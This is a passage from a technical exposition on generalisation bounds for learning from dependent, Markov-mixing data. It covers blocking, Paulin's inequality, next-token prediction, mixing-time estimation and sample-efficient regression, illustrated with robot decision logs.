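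Counting blocks can also give a weaker bound than dependent data allow. Yu considered classes of finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how many patterns of labels a class can produce. If the mixing coefficients fall slightly faster than k^(−s), the largest gap in such a class shrinks at the rate n^(−s/(1 + s)). For s = 1 this is n^(−1/2), as with independent data, whereas the simple block count grows only as n^(1/2), which would give a gap of order n^(−1/4).

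### Blocks or whole episodes

Joining the 200 episodes of log B end to end gives one sequence. The breaks between episodes can only reduce the dependence, so the calculation above applies and gives 892 blocks. Counting these blocks instead of whole episodes lowers the bound on the gap from 0.364 to 0.175.

A joined log is not stationary, because dependence stops at fixed places and episodes may all begin from the same position. *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples* (Barrera and Gobet, 2021) shows how to transfer bounds from independent to β-mixing data without assuming stationarity. The finite-class bound doesn't need stationarity either, because Hoeffding's inequality allows blocks with different distributions. L(h) then means the expected loss averaged over all positions in an episode.

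In log A, a block of 112 decisions is longer than an episode, so we can use a whole episode of 100 decisions as the block. The episodes are independent, so no probability is lost to dependence, and there is no need to separate the odd-numbered episodes from the even ones. Blocking with that separation gives μ = 1,000 and a bound of 0.164, while counting all 2,000 episodes gives a bound of 0.115.

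In general, blocking gives an effective count of n/(2a) = m × T/(2a), which exceeds the number of episodes, m, only if T > 2a. Blocking is therefore worth doing when an episode is longer than two blocks. In the running example, two blocks are about 224 decisions, or 22 times the distance over which the dependence falls by a factor of e.

Colouring can do slightly better than blocking in log B. If every 159th decision gets the same colour, each of the 159 colours has about 1,257 decisions. Replacing the decisions in every colour with independent copies uses about nβ(159) = 0.025 of the failure probability. The union bound now covers 159 colours instead of two halves, but the gap still falls to 0.153.

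All these figures assume that the new data are independent of the log, as a new episode would be. Forecasting the next items of the same series is a different task, because those items depend on the training data. *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) analyses this task for stable learners, whose predictions change little when one training example changes. Suppose changing one example never alters any loss by more than s. Then the learner's expected loss on the next item is within bs + Mβ(b) of the expected loss that the same learner, trained without its last b examples, would have on an independent item. The first term covers the effect of dropping those examples, and the second covers the dependence that remains across the gap. For s = 1/200,000, M = 1 and b = 100, the difference in the running example is at most about 0.0005.

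### A count from the mixing time

McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent data. It applies to any function f for which changing the ith item alters f by at most cᵢ. Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, proved a version for Markov chains:

P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2t² / (τ_min × Σcᵢ²)).

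For independent data, the same formula holds without τ_min. If f is the training loss of one rule, every cᵢ is 1/n and the exponent becomes −2(n/τ_min)t², so the effective count is n/τ_min. The factor of 2 in front of the exponential covers deviations in both directions, and we can drop it because the gap needs only one. There is no separate term for the remaining dependence, so the union bound works as it does for independent examples.

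The definition of τ_min starts from the mixing time. Let τ(η) be the smallest number of steps after which the distributions from any two starting states are within η of each other in total variation distance. Then

τ_min = the smallest value of τ(η) × ((2 − η)/(1 − η))² over all η with 0 ≤ η < 1.

In the proof, Paulin cuts the chain into blocks of length τ(η) and works out how far a change in one block can spread. The change may alter the next block completely. It affects the block after that with probability at most η, the following one with probability at most η², and so on. Including the changed block, the sum is 1 + 1 + η + η² + … = (2 − η)/(1 − η). The bound contains the square of this sum multiplied by the block length. A smaller η reduces the sum but requires longer blocks. Paulin notes that applying earlier theorems to single steps instead of blocks would have given a bound with the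 square of the mixing time.

Even independent data have τ_min = 4. The starting state has no effect after one step, so τ(0) = 1, and at η = 0 the other factor is 2² = 4. No other η gives a smaller product, since τ(η) is at least 1 and the other factor grows with η. The formula therefore treats 200,000 independent decisions as 50,000, which doubles the gap from 0.0115 to 0.023. This fourfold reduction comes from the allowance for the next block, which the proof includes even when the blocks are independent.

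In the running example, the distance between the distributions from the two least similar starting states falls as e^(−k/10). The best choice is η ≈ 0.55, for which τ(η) = 6 and the second factor is about 10.3. This gives τ_min ≈ 62 and an effective count of about 3,200. The inequality allows the chain's transition probabilities to change over time, so it still holds across breaks between episodes, and both logs have the same effective count.

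| | Count, log A | Gap, log A | Count, log B | Gap, log B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | 2,000 | 0.115 | 200 | 0.364 |
| Blocking | 1,000 | 0.164 | 892 | 0.175 |
| Paulin's inequality | 3,222 | 0.091 | 3,222 | 0.091 |

Paulin's inequality gives the best result for both logs. It beats counting episodes whenever T exceeds τ_min, so episodes need only be longer than 62 decisions rather than 224.

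Textbooks more often give the mixing time t_mix, the number of steps after which the distribution from every starting state is within 1/4 of the long-run distribution. For a chain whose rules do not change, τ_min is at most 9 × t_mix. It is about 4 × t_mix if the chain has a cutoff, where the distance to the long-run distribution stays large for a while and then drops abruptly. In the running example t_mix is 14, so the factor of 9 gives an upper bound of 126 on τ_min and a count of about 1,600, half of what the direct calculation gives.

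The better count depends on a stronger assumption. The coefficient β(k) averages over pasts, whereas τ(η) has to hold for the worst pair of starting states. Suppose the robot gets stuck in one corner for about 500 steps on average, but spends only one decision in 100 million there. The corner changes β(k) by about 10⁻⁸, which makes no practical difference to blocking. But if the robot starts in the corner, the effect of its starting state takes about fifty times as long to fade, so τ_min rises to about 3,100 and the count falls to 64. If we can't rule out such traps, blocking is the safer method. Both methods need a mixing rate, and estimating it from data is a separate problem.

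The state must also contain everything that affects the future. A single camera image is usually not enough, because it may leave out the robot's speed or destination. Paulin also covers hidden Markov chains, in which each observation depends only on an underlying state and independent noise. The observations need not form a Markov chain, and the mixing time of the underlying chain replaces τ(η).

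For averages, Paulin obtains sharper results from the spectral gap, which measures how quickly correlations die out in a stationary chain. For reversible chains, which look the same run forwards or backwards, the main term contains the long-run variance of the average, which was used to calculate the count of 10,000. A further term limits the effect of rare events. For an unbroken sequence of 200,000 decisions in the running example, the inequality and a union bound give a generalisation gap of about 0.07. The proof published in 2015 was incomplete for general state spaces. Paulin's later correction requires either a finite number of states or an even n, and gives a slightly weaker bound for odd n.

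### Next-token prediction

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, used Paulin's inequality to bound the generalisation gap for this task. The training data S are m independent sequences of T tokens, and W is the trained model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Their main theorem states that

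E[gap] ≤ (2B(1 + 2ρ) + ln V) × √(τ_min × I(S;W) / (2mT)).

Here ρ is the context length, the number of earlier tokens the model sees, and V is the vocabulary size. The model's raw scores, before it turns them into probabilities, lie between −B and B.

The mutual information I(S;W) measures how much information the trained model W contains about its training data S. It is zero if the learner ignores the data. If the learner picks one of |H| rules, I(S;W) is at most ln|H| and can be much smaller, so it replaces ln|H| in the bound.

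I(S;W) enters through a comparison between the usual distribution of the data and their distribution given the trained model. Under the usual distribution, the data are independent of the model, so the expected gap is zero and Paulin's inequality limits how far the gap can deviate from zero. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then limits how much larger the expected gap can be under the other distribution, using a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Averaged over models, that measure is I(S;W). The result limits the average gap over repeated training runs, but does not limit how often the gap in a single run will exceed that bound.

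Kavian and colleagues also derive a bound for a loss that is either 0 or 1. If the chain's state consists of the last ρ tokens, the factor in front of the square root becomes 1. With the running example's τ_min of 62 and an I(S;W) of 50, the average gap is at most 0.088, close to the 0.091 from the union bound.

Mutual information can be infinite if the parameters are continuous and training uses no randomness. Kavian and colleagues therefore give another version of the bound, which replaces the model with a compressed copy. This version uses the information in the copy, plus an allowance for how much the compression changes the gap.

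A longer context increases the first factor because each token affects more predictions. Changing one token alters the loss for predicting that token by at most 2B + ln V. It also alters the losses for up to ρ later predictions that have the token in their context, each by at most 4B. With B = 10 and a vocabulary of 8,000, the factor rises from 109 at ρ = 2 to about 5,150 at ρ = 128.

The main theorem requires care when the next token depends on more than one earlier token, because Paulin's inequality is for Markov chains and the tokens alone don't then form one. For example, let the first two tokens be independent coin flips and let every later token copy the one two places before it. Neighbouring tokens are independent, so the definition gives τ(0) = 1 and τ_min = 4, yet a sequence of any length contains only two coin flips.

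The version that treats the last ρ tokens as the state avoids this problem, and its factor for the log loss is 2B + ln V. The context length still matters because each token stays in the state until it leaves the context. The mixing time is therefore at least ρ, and τ_min is at least 4ρ. If nothing else changes, the bound grows at least as fast as √ρ, which is still much slower than growth in proportion to ρ.

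Kavian and colleagues tested the effect of context length on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. They trained a new model of about 25 million parameters for each of seven context lengths from 2 to 128 tokens, using 8 per cent of the training stories and holding back a tenth of those tokens for testing. The training loss fell substantially as the context grew. The test loss also fell over most of the range and then levelled off, so the gap between the two losses widened, most sharply at the longest contexts, even though predictions on the test data did not get worse.

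The longer context may not be the only cause of the gap, since more training can widen it by itself. Every model trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 64 passages, and each passage was as long as the context. The models with a context of 128 were therefore trained on about 82 million predictions, compared with 1.3 million for those with a context of 2.

Their second experiment avoids this problem because each passage supplied a single prediction, whatever its length. It used the temperature readings in ETTh2, an hourly record from an electricity transformer, sorted into 20 levels. The average test loss over five runs fell from about 0.82 at a context of 2 to about 0.73 at around 32, then rose slightly. The gap grew from about 0.07 to about 0.17, or about 2.4-fold, from the shortest contexts to the longest. Over the same range, the first factor in the main theorem grows at least 40-fold for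 any B above 1. The theorem seems to predict the direction of the effect much better than its size, although the experiment did not measure I(S;W), which may also change with the context length.

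## Estimating how long dependence lasts

Every count based on blocks or on τ_min needs a mixing rate. We chose the rate in the running example, but the rate for a real log is unknown. The gap from Paulin's inequality, for example, grows with the square root of τ_min. At the true value of 62, the gap is 0.091 for both logs. Assuming 10 instead would give 0.036, and assuming 250 would give 0.182.

### When we can avoid estimating

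We can count whole episodes without knowing a mixing time, as long as the episodes are independent. A mixing time improves on that count only if we can show that τ_min is below the episode length, which is 100 for log A and 1,000 for log B, so an upper limit on τ_min is enough. The problem is hardest for a single unbroken run, which has no separate episodes to count.

If we know the rules of the environment, we can sometimes derive the limit. Suppose a simulator moves the robot to a fresh random situation with probability at least p at every step, whatever its current state. If two copies of the process start in different states and share the same random draws, the first fresh draw puts both in the same situation, and they stay together from then on. The probability that they are still apart after k steps is at most (1 − p)^k, so the total variation distance between their distributions is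 also at most (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.095, this reproduces the running example. For a small chain with known transition probabilities, we can also raise the transition matrix to the k-th power and compare the rows of the result.

A limit on how long dependence lasts applies to one policy in one environment. The starting point may affect later states for far longer under a policy that drives in circles than under one that explores, so the limit has to be recalculated for each new policy.

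### An interval from a single path

If we don't know the dynamics, we have to estimate the mixing time from the same log we want to use in the bound. This is circular, because the precision of the estimate depends on how much independent evidence the log contains, which depends on the mixing time.

*Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first method for computing a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single path alone. The chain must be reversible and have a finite, known list of states. It must also be ergodic, which means that it can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. The method counts how often each state follows each other state. By the Markov property, each visit to a state gives a fresh draw of the next one, so the error in a state's estimated transition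 probabilities depends on the number of visits to that state and not on the mixing time. From these estimates, the method computes the long-run share of time in each state and the spectral gap γ, which is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than 1. It then calculates how far errors in the estimated transition probabilities could have moved the gap. The width of the interval shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

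The final step converts the gap into a mixing time. If π_min is the long-run probability of the rarest state, then

(1/γ − 1) × ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ (1/γ) × ln(4/π_min).

Estimating t_mix from the spectral gap can make the bound much looser. Suppose the running example has 1,000 equally likely situations, so that γ = 0.095 and π_min = 0.001. Even if we knew both numbers exactly, the formula would only place t_mix between 7 and 87, while the true value is 14. The upper end gives a τ_min of up to 9 × 87 = 783, an effective count of about 255 and a generalisation gap of 0.32. This is hardly better than counting the 200 episodes of log B. Paulin's inequality for averages avoids this loss by using the spectral gap directly, but it needs a stationary chain.

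An interval estimate of how long dependence lasts can miss the true value, and the probability of this adds to the bound's own failure probability. To keep the total at 0.05, we could allow 0.025 for each and use the end of the interval that gives the loosest bound.

### How much data an estimate needs

Hsu and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably estimate the spectral gap from a short path. Their first proof compares two chains, each with a common state and a rare one. Both move from the common state to the rare one with probability, say, 10⁻⁶. In the first chain, the rare state lasts a single step almost every time. In the second, the chain stays there with probability 1/2 at each step. The spectral gaps are 1 and about 1/2, but a path that never reaches the rare state looks the same in both. For any estimator and any path length up to 250,000 steps, which includes a log of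 200,000 decisions, there is a chain of this kind for which the estimate of the gap is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8.

Estimation can also be difficult when no state is rare. The second proof uses d states, all about equally common, but the chain may stay in one of them about twice as long as in the others. That would halve the spectral gap, so an estimator has to see every state to rule it out. The path must have at least on the order of d × ln(d)/γ steps, or about ln(d)/γ visits to each state on average. With 1,000 situations in the running example, the robot would need about 79,000 decisions on average to see every situation at least once. With a million situations, a log of 200,000 decisions would include at most about 19,000 of the situations.

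Later work came close to these limits. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in an extended version under the same title, cut the data needed for an estimate by a factor of roughly 1/γ², or about 110 in the running example. When the gap is near zero, even a small error is large relative to it, so they keep only every second state, then every fourth, and so on, until the estimated gap of the thinned chain exceeds 0.31. In the running example the gap rises from 0.095 to 0.18 and then 0.33, so the method stops at every fourth state and converts the estimate back to the gap of the original chain. Wolfer (2019), in *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time*, constructs intervals for general ergodic chains, but suggests trying longer skips only once the path length is on the order of the square of the number of states. For 1,000 states, that is about a million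 steps.

Blocking uses β(k), which averages over pasts and so largely ignores very rare states. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (Wolfer and Alquier, 2024) shows how to estimate β(k) from a single path, and defines the average mixing time as the number of steps until β(k) falls to a chosen level ξ. *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (Judd and Esposito, 2026) proves that the data needed must grow at least in proportion to t_mix/(ξε)², where ε is the relative error allowed in the level. For chains that mix at a uniform rate from every state, this lower bound nearly matches what the known method achieves.

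The square of ξ is a serious problem for blocking. In the running example, blocks of 112 decisions relied on a β of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. With ε = 1/4 and t_mix = 14, the expression comes to about 10¹² decisions. The constants in the proof are too loose for this to be a strict minimum, but a log of 200,000 decisions is clearly far too short to measure β at that level.

Measuring β while it is still large and extrapolating to smaller values assumes that it does not plateau in between. The worst-case mixing time allows extrapolation, because if every starting state is within 1/4 of the long-run distribution after 14 steps, it is within 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ after 17 × 14 = 238. Judd and Esposito point out that β has no such property. For example, suppose a process spends one decision in 1,000 in a trap that takes a million steps to leave. Its β(k) may fall quickly to about 0.002, but it then stays there for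 hundreds of thousands of steps. With δ = 0.05, blocking could then use no more than 13 blocks.

### A fixed condition or a slow one

All these methods assume that the log records the full state. Suppose instead that a warehouse floor is either dry or wet, the log does not record which, and a rule errs on 2 per cent of decisions on a dry floor and 20 per cent on a wet one. We have one unbroken run of 200,000 decisions, which could come from any of three worlds:

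- A fair coin decides the floor's condition at the start, and it never changes.
- A fair coin decides the condition at the start, and it switches with probability 10⁻⁷ at each decision.
- The floor is always dry, and no other condition is possible.

If a coin toss permanently fixes the floor's condition, the effect of the toss never fades and the mixing time is infinite. If the condition can switch, the mixing time is about 3.5 million steps. If the floor is always dry, it adds nothing to the mixing time. A log from a dry floor will usually look the same in all three cases, because even when the condition can switch, the log has a 0.98 probability of containing no switch.

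Suppose a procedure is right at least 95 per cent of the time when a coin toss has fixed the condition. Half of those logs have a dry floor, so the procedure must give no finite mixing time for at least 90 per cent of the dry logs. It then fails to give one just as often when the floor is always dry, where a finite answer would be correct. Estimating the loss has the same problem, because a dry log shows an error of about 2 per cent, while the average over both conditions is 11 per cent.

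One option is to assume an upper limit on how long dependence lasts instead of estimating it. In *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) do this for a learner that explores in one unbroken run, with background noise it cannot control. The learner takes an upper bound on the noise's mixing time as input and uses it to space its samples far enough apart to be nearly independent. The number of steps it needs grows at most linearly with that bound. Their experiments used deliberately loose bounds of 40 and 300 steps in two simulated environments with known dynamics.

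Restarts can solve the problem if each episode gets a newly drawn floor. Log B's 200 episodes would then almost certainly include both conditions. If every episode takes place on the same floor, restarts do not help, and the independent unit is the warehouse.

### Autocorrelation of rewards

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) use Paulin's τ_min to certify the expected reward of simulated robots in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. The robots have continuous positions and speeds, so there is no finite list of states to count. They therefore estimate τ_min from the autocorrelation of the rewards, which is the correlation between rewards k steps apart and is easy to compute as the data arrive. An overestimate of τ_min only loosens the certificate, but an underestimate makes it overconfident. They therefore start from a cautious value, check the rewards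 against features of the state, and keep the largest estimate so far.

Two errors are easy to make with this method. The first is to use the decay time, 10 steps in the running example, in place of the much larger τ_min. The second is to subtract each episode's own average before computing the correlation. An episode of log A is equivalent to only five or six independent decisions, so its average has about 18 per cent of the variance of a single loss. Subtracting it makes the correlation appear to reach zero after about 17 steps, when it is still 0.18. Subtracting the average over all episodes avoids this. However, a single run on a dry floor has no other average to subtract, so the floor's effect disappears from the calculation.

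Zitouni and colleagues tested how much τ_min matters by fixing it at levels from 1 to 1,000 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Larger values gave looser certificates that were still informative, and they conclude that choosing a cautious value is workable. The test shows how the certificate responds to τ_min, but not whether the autocorrelation estimate is right, since nobody knows the true value for HalfCheetah.

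The low end of the range, 1, is not a possible value of τ_min, which by definition is at least 4, the value for independent data. Setting it to 1 turns Paulin's inequality into McDiarmid's for independent data, as Zitouni and colleagues note. For the same data and policies, the resulting margin is half the smallest that Paulin's theorem could justify. The high end, 1,000, may not be an overestimate. The certificates used 100 rollouts (episodes) of 500 steps. If the rollouts are independent, no dependence lasts beyond 500 steps, so τ(0) is at most 500 and τ_min is at most 4 × 500 = 2,000. Only that limit is safe without an assumption about how quickly dependence fades within a rollout. A value of 1,000 assumes some fading, but is probably ample for a running robot.

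A more basic problem is that uncorrelated rewards can still depend on one another. Suppose the robot has a calm mode, in which every reward is exactly 0.5, and a rough mode, in which a fair coin flip sets each reward to 0 or 1. The robot switches modes with probability 1/1,000 at each step. The mean reward is 0.5 in both modes, so rewards have zero correlation at every lag. But a reward of 0.5 shows that the robot is in the calm mode and will probably stay there for hundreds of steps.

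A rule that always predicts a reward of 0.5, with absolute error as its loss, has a loss of 0 in the calm mode and 0.5 in the rough one. The correlation of this loss at lag k is about e^(−k/500). By the variance formula, 200,000 of these losses have an effective sample size of about 200, although the reward autocorrelation implies the full 200,000. A bound for a whole class has to cover such rules. Computing the autocorrelation of squared rewards, of state features and of the losses of several different rules would reveal the dependence in this case, but it could still miss dependence in others.

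### A proxy based on Wasserstein distance

A more sensitive approach compares whole distributions. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) does this for deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to predict the future reward of each action. The paper uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Its theory relies on a coefficient that measures the average Wasserstein distance between two distributions of the state and action k steps ahead, one given the whole past and the other without that knowledge. This coefficient is also written τ but is unrelated to the mixing time.

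One method approximates dependence at lag k by taking each moment in a recorded sequence and finding the 20 other moments with the most similar state and action. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between the outcomes k steps after those 20 moments and the outcomes at all moments. The score for lag k is the largest such distance, minus the score obtained after shuffling the outcomes at random.

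They averaged the scores over 500 rollouts of a trained policy in each of three standard test environments. Dependence faded fairly quickly in FrozenLake, a walk across a grid of ice, and in LunarLander, which simulates a landing spacecraft. In both, the decay looked roughly exponential. Dependence faded much more slowly in CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, so a bound that assumes exponential mixing would need a better justification there. The training batches, which they drew from stored data in separated blocks, showed roughly exponential decay in all three environments.

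Halgryn and colleagues call the score a proxy rather than an estimate of the true coefficient. The true coefficient uses the whole past, but the proxy uses only the current state and action, and discarding information can lower the measured dependence but not raise it. In the earlier sequence where each token copied the one two places before, the proxy would show no dependence at any odd lag. Taking the largest distance raises the score and subtracting the shuffled distance lowers it, so the score is not a reliable upper or lower bound on the true coefficient. The results also come from a single training run per environment.

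Some features of the curves come from the limited length of batches and episodes rather than from the environments. The scores for training batches drop to zero at lag 107 because a batch has 128 items. From that lag on, at most 21 moments remain, so the 20 neighbours of each moment include all the others (128 − 1 − 20 = 107). The same happens at lag 479 in CartPole, whose episodes last at most 500 steps.

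Even an exact Wasserstein distance would not be enough for the blocking bound, which uses β. The distance may be small simply because the outcomes are close together, whereas β includes the full difference in probability however close they are.

### Checks on a real log

We can test an assumed mixing rate in ways that need no theory of the environment. Each test can show that the rate is wrong but cannot prove it right.

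One check is to hold out test data in several ways and compare the errors. If we hold out decisions at random, most test decisions have close neighbours in the training data. Holding out whole episodes removes those neighbours, and holding out whole tasks, such as warehouses, also removes what episodes of the same task share. Suppose the held-out error in log A is 5.2 per cent when we split by decision, 6.5 per cent by episode and 11 per cent by warehouse. The learner has then learned a little that applies only to the training episodes and much more that applies only to the training warehouses, so a guarantee for new warehouses can't be based on the number of decisions or episodes. For the file of 1,000 examples copied 200 times, a random split would put copies of nearly every test example in the training set, and a learner that had only memorised them would have almost no test error.

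Equal errors are weaker evidence than unequal ones. A rule may be too simple to memorise anything about an episode, so its three errors agree even though its losses come in long streaks. The comparison also covers only the rules that the learner chose. No split can reveal the effect of a simulator or grader that all the data share. The split by warehouse is also imprecise. If error rates differ between warehouses with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the average over 8 held-out warehouses has a standard error of 1.4 points.

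Another check is to vary the block length. We cut the log into blocks of *a* decisions and compute a fixed rule's average loss in each. The variance of those averages, multiplied by *a* and divided by the variance of a single loss, estimates the design effect. The estimate should level off once blocks are much longer than the dependence lasts. In the running example it is 7.4 for blocks of 10, 18.0 for blocks of 100 and 19.8 for blocks of 1,000, close to its limit of 20. If it were still rising at 1,000, our assumed mixing rate would be wrong. A further rise when blocks span several consecutive episodes suggests that the episodes are not independent, perhaps because a battery is running down.

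This check can't detect anything that changes more slowly than the longest block. There are also few long blocks, which makes the estimated variance less precise. With 200 blocks, its standard error is about 10 per cent. The check also measures only variance, so the ten coin flips would pass it. We should not pick the block length that gives the smallest bound, because shorter blocks always give a smaller bound if we ignore the remaining dependence between them.

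If collecting data is easy, we can also compare the spread of results across repeated runs with the spread that our effective count predicts. For example, we could collect 20 new logs the size of log B for a fixed rule with an error rate of 5 per cent. If decisions were independent, the standard deviation of the average error across logs would be 0.05 percentage points. With an effective count of 10,000, it would be 0.22 points. If we observe 0.6 points, the true effective count for this rule is about 1,300.

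Twenty runs determine a standard deviation to within about 16 per cent, which is enough to separate 0.05 from 0.22 but not 0.22 from 0.25. We have to keep the rule fixed across runs, because retraining it would add the randomness of training. Each run must also draw afresh whatever counts as new under the guarantee, because twenty runs in the same warehouse cannot show how results vary between warehouses. If one run in a hundred goes badly wrong, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the twenty will.

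## When dependent decisions count in full

Blocking and Paulin's inequality both divide the number of decisions by some measure of how long dependence lasts. That division is often an artefact of the proof. For some learning problems, 200,000 dependent decisions are as informative as 200,000 independent ones, and the mixing time affects only how much data we need before this holds.

### Three rates for p parameters

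The results that count every decision bound the excess loss, not the generalisation gap. The excess loss is the expected loss of the learned rule minus the lowest expected loss in the class. Suppose a robot's sensors are noisier on wet floors and a log comes entirely from a dry floor. The learner may still estimate the robot's dynamics accurately, which makes its excess loss small on both floors, but its training loss will be lower than its expected loss, which also covers wet floors.

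A problem is realisable if the model class contains the true process. An agnostic analysis does not assume this. For a realisable problem with p parameters and n independent examples, the excess squared error or negative log-likelihood is typically of order p/n. This is much smaller than the gap, which is typically of order √(p/n).

For m independent episodes of T decisions, Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, compare three rates:

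- p/m, which comes from treating each episode as one example;
- κp/(mT), which comes from blocking, where κ is the spacing at which decisions are nearly independent;
- p/(mT), which counts every decision.

If β(k) is at most Ce^(−rk), then κ is about ln(CmT/δ)/r. In the running example this is 10 × ln(200,000/0.05), or 152. The rates below are for p = 50 and omit constant factors and the noise variance.

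| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| p/m | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| κp/(mT) | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| p/(mT) | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

Counting every decision improves on the better of the other two rates by a factor of 100 in log A and 152 in log B. Classical statistics predicts the rate p/(mT) in the limit of infinitely many episodes, if every decision carries some information about every parameter. It is harder to determine when this rate holds for a finite log.

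### New noise on correlated inputs

Linear regression with one input shows why the full count is possible. At each step the learner sees an input x_t and an output y_t = wx_t + ξ_t, where w is the unknown slope and ξ_t is noise with variance σ². The inputs may be strongly correlated over time. The noise is a martingale difference, which means that its expected value is zero given the current input and everything earlier. The least-squares estimate ŵ then has the error

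ŵ − w = (x₁ξ₁ + … + xₙξₙ) / (x₁² + … + xₙ²).

To find the variance of the numerator, we need the mean of each product x_sξ_s × x_tξ_t. If s is earlier than t, everything in the product except ξ_t is already known when x_t arrives, and ξ_t has mean zero, so the product has mean zero however strongly x_s and x_t are correlated. Only the n squared terms remain, so the numerator has variance nσ²v, where v is the mean of x_t². If the denominator is close to its mean nv, the error has variance σ²/(nv), the same as for independent data.

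The dependence between inputs affects only the denominator of the slope estimate. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and correlation e^(−k/10), their squares have correlation e^(−k/5). By the variance formula, 200,000 squares then count as about 20,000 independent ones, enough to keep the denominator within about 1 per cent of its mean. The dependence therefore changes the variance of the slope by a few per cent at most, whereas dividing the sample size by the mixing time would have raised it many times over. But in a log of 20 decisions, all the inputs might be close to zero, and the slope would be almost unknown. The mixing time therefore still affects the burn-in, which is how long the log must be before the dependence has little effect.

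If the noise also had correlation e^(−k/10) and was independent of the inputs, the products x_tξ_t would have correlation e^(−k/5). The effective count for the slope would then fall to about 19,900, which is Bartlett's figure.

### Many episodes in place of mixing

Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, study linear regression with p inputs, fitted by ordinary least squares to m independent episodes of T decisions each. They prove that all mT decisions can count in full without any mixing. Once m exceeds a constant multiple of p, the worst-case excess loss is of order p/(mT) for any T, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

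The result requires that the true relationship is linear, the noise is a martingale difference with thin tails, and the test episodes are no longer than the training episodes. The inputs must also vary enough, which Tu and colleagues call the trajectory small-ball condition. In any window of a certain length, the inputs must be unlikely to have almost no component in any given direction, whatever happened before the window.

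Even an episode that repeats one random input T times can satisfy this condition. In the earlier case, copying 1,000 examples 200 times added no evidence because the errors were copied too. If a robot takes a new measurement of the output each time it sees the same input, the noise averages out over the 200 measurements and every row counts. The learner still needs at least p different inputs to determine p coefficients. With fewer than p episodes of this kind, the excess loss would not go to zero, however long the episodes became.

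Tu and colleagues study linear dynamical systems, in which each state is a fixed linear function of the previous one plus noise, when there are fewer episodes than parameters. If the system does not grow exponentially and some further conditions hold, the worst-case excess loss is of order p²/(m²T), up to logarithms, for test episodes as long as the training episodes. Splitting 200,000 decisions into m = 10 episodes of T = 20,000, with p = 50, would give 0.00125, five times the figure when every decision counts in full. Longer test episodes can also raise the loss. With enough training episodes, testing on 1,000 steps after training on 100 multiplies the worst-case rate by ten, and for a system that grows exponentially the increase can be exponential in the number of extra steps.

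If the data mix, a few episodes or even a single one can be enough. The rate p/(mT) then holds once mT exceeds τp, up to constants and logarithms, where τ is the mixing time. In the running example the mixing time t_mix is 14, so the threshold for p = 50 is about 700 decisions, far fewer than either log contains.

*Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-state chain to show that a burn-in of this kind is unavoidable. Each state has its own coefficient. The chain spends a fraction 1/c of its time in the rarer state and leaves the common one with probability of order 1/(cτ) per step. A path that never reaches the rarer state gives no information about that state's coefficient, even if the outputs contain no noise. Such paths are common until the number of decisions is well above cτ.

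### Square loss beyond linear rules

In *Learning with little mixing* (2022), Ziemann and Tu extended the idea to non-linear regression with the square loss. According to Shekhtman and colleagues, the result requires a realisable problem and trajectory hypercontractivity, which prevents two candidate rules from differing mainly on rare inputs. The mixing time then affects only the burn-in, not the main rate.

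The argument again relies on noise with mean zero given the past. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, drop that assumption. They return to blocking but use Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of a block's total loss, which is k times the range of one loss whether or not the k losses depend on one another. Bernstein's uses the variance of the total, which grows only k-fold if the losses are independent. For a single rule and independent blocks of k decisions, their version limits the gap to

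2√(v_k × ln(1/δ)/n) + 4k × ln(1/δ)/(3n),

where v_k is the variance of a block's total loss divided by k.

The episodes of log A can serve as blocks of length k = 100. For one rule with an error rate of 5 per cent and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of 0.027. Bernstein's gives 0.0092 with the correlation in the running example, and would give 0.0037 if the decisions were independent. The main term in Bernstein's inequality therefore grows only with the dependence that the losses actually have. The second term depends on k, but it shrinks as 1/n and soon becomes unimportant.

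Extending this to a whole class can bring the factor k back. Among rules that are close to the best one, the variance term becomes small while the term with k does not. Ziemann and colleagues avoid this by assuming a weakly sub-Gaussian class, in which two rules that nearly agree on average cannot differ too much on rare inputs. Finite classes, bounded classes of smooth functions and linear regression on inputs with thin tails all qualify. The class must also be convex or realisable, because minimising the training loss can otherwise work badly even on independent data. For p parameters and stationary data that mix fast enough, the main term in the excess loss is then of order

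V × (p + ln(1/δ))/n.

Here V measures the variance of the whole sum of errors, each multiplied by a difference between rules. When the noise is new at every step, V is σ² and all n decisions count. For the persistent noise in the earlier regression, V would be about 10σ², so the n decisions would count as about n/10. The mixing time no longer appears in the main term, but correlated errors still reduce the effective count.

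The burn-in can also be very long. Shekhtman and colleagues note that for general bounded, smooth functions, the known constants get worse as the dimension of the data increases, and the amount of data required may grow exponentially with the dimension.

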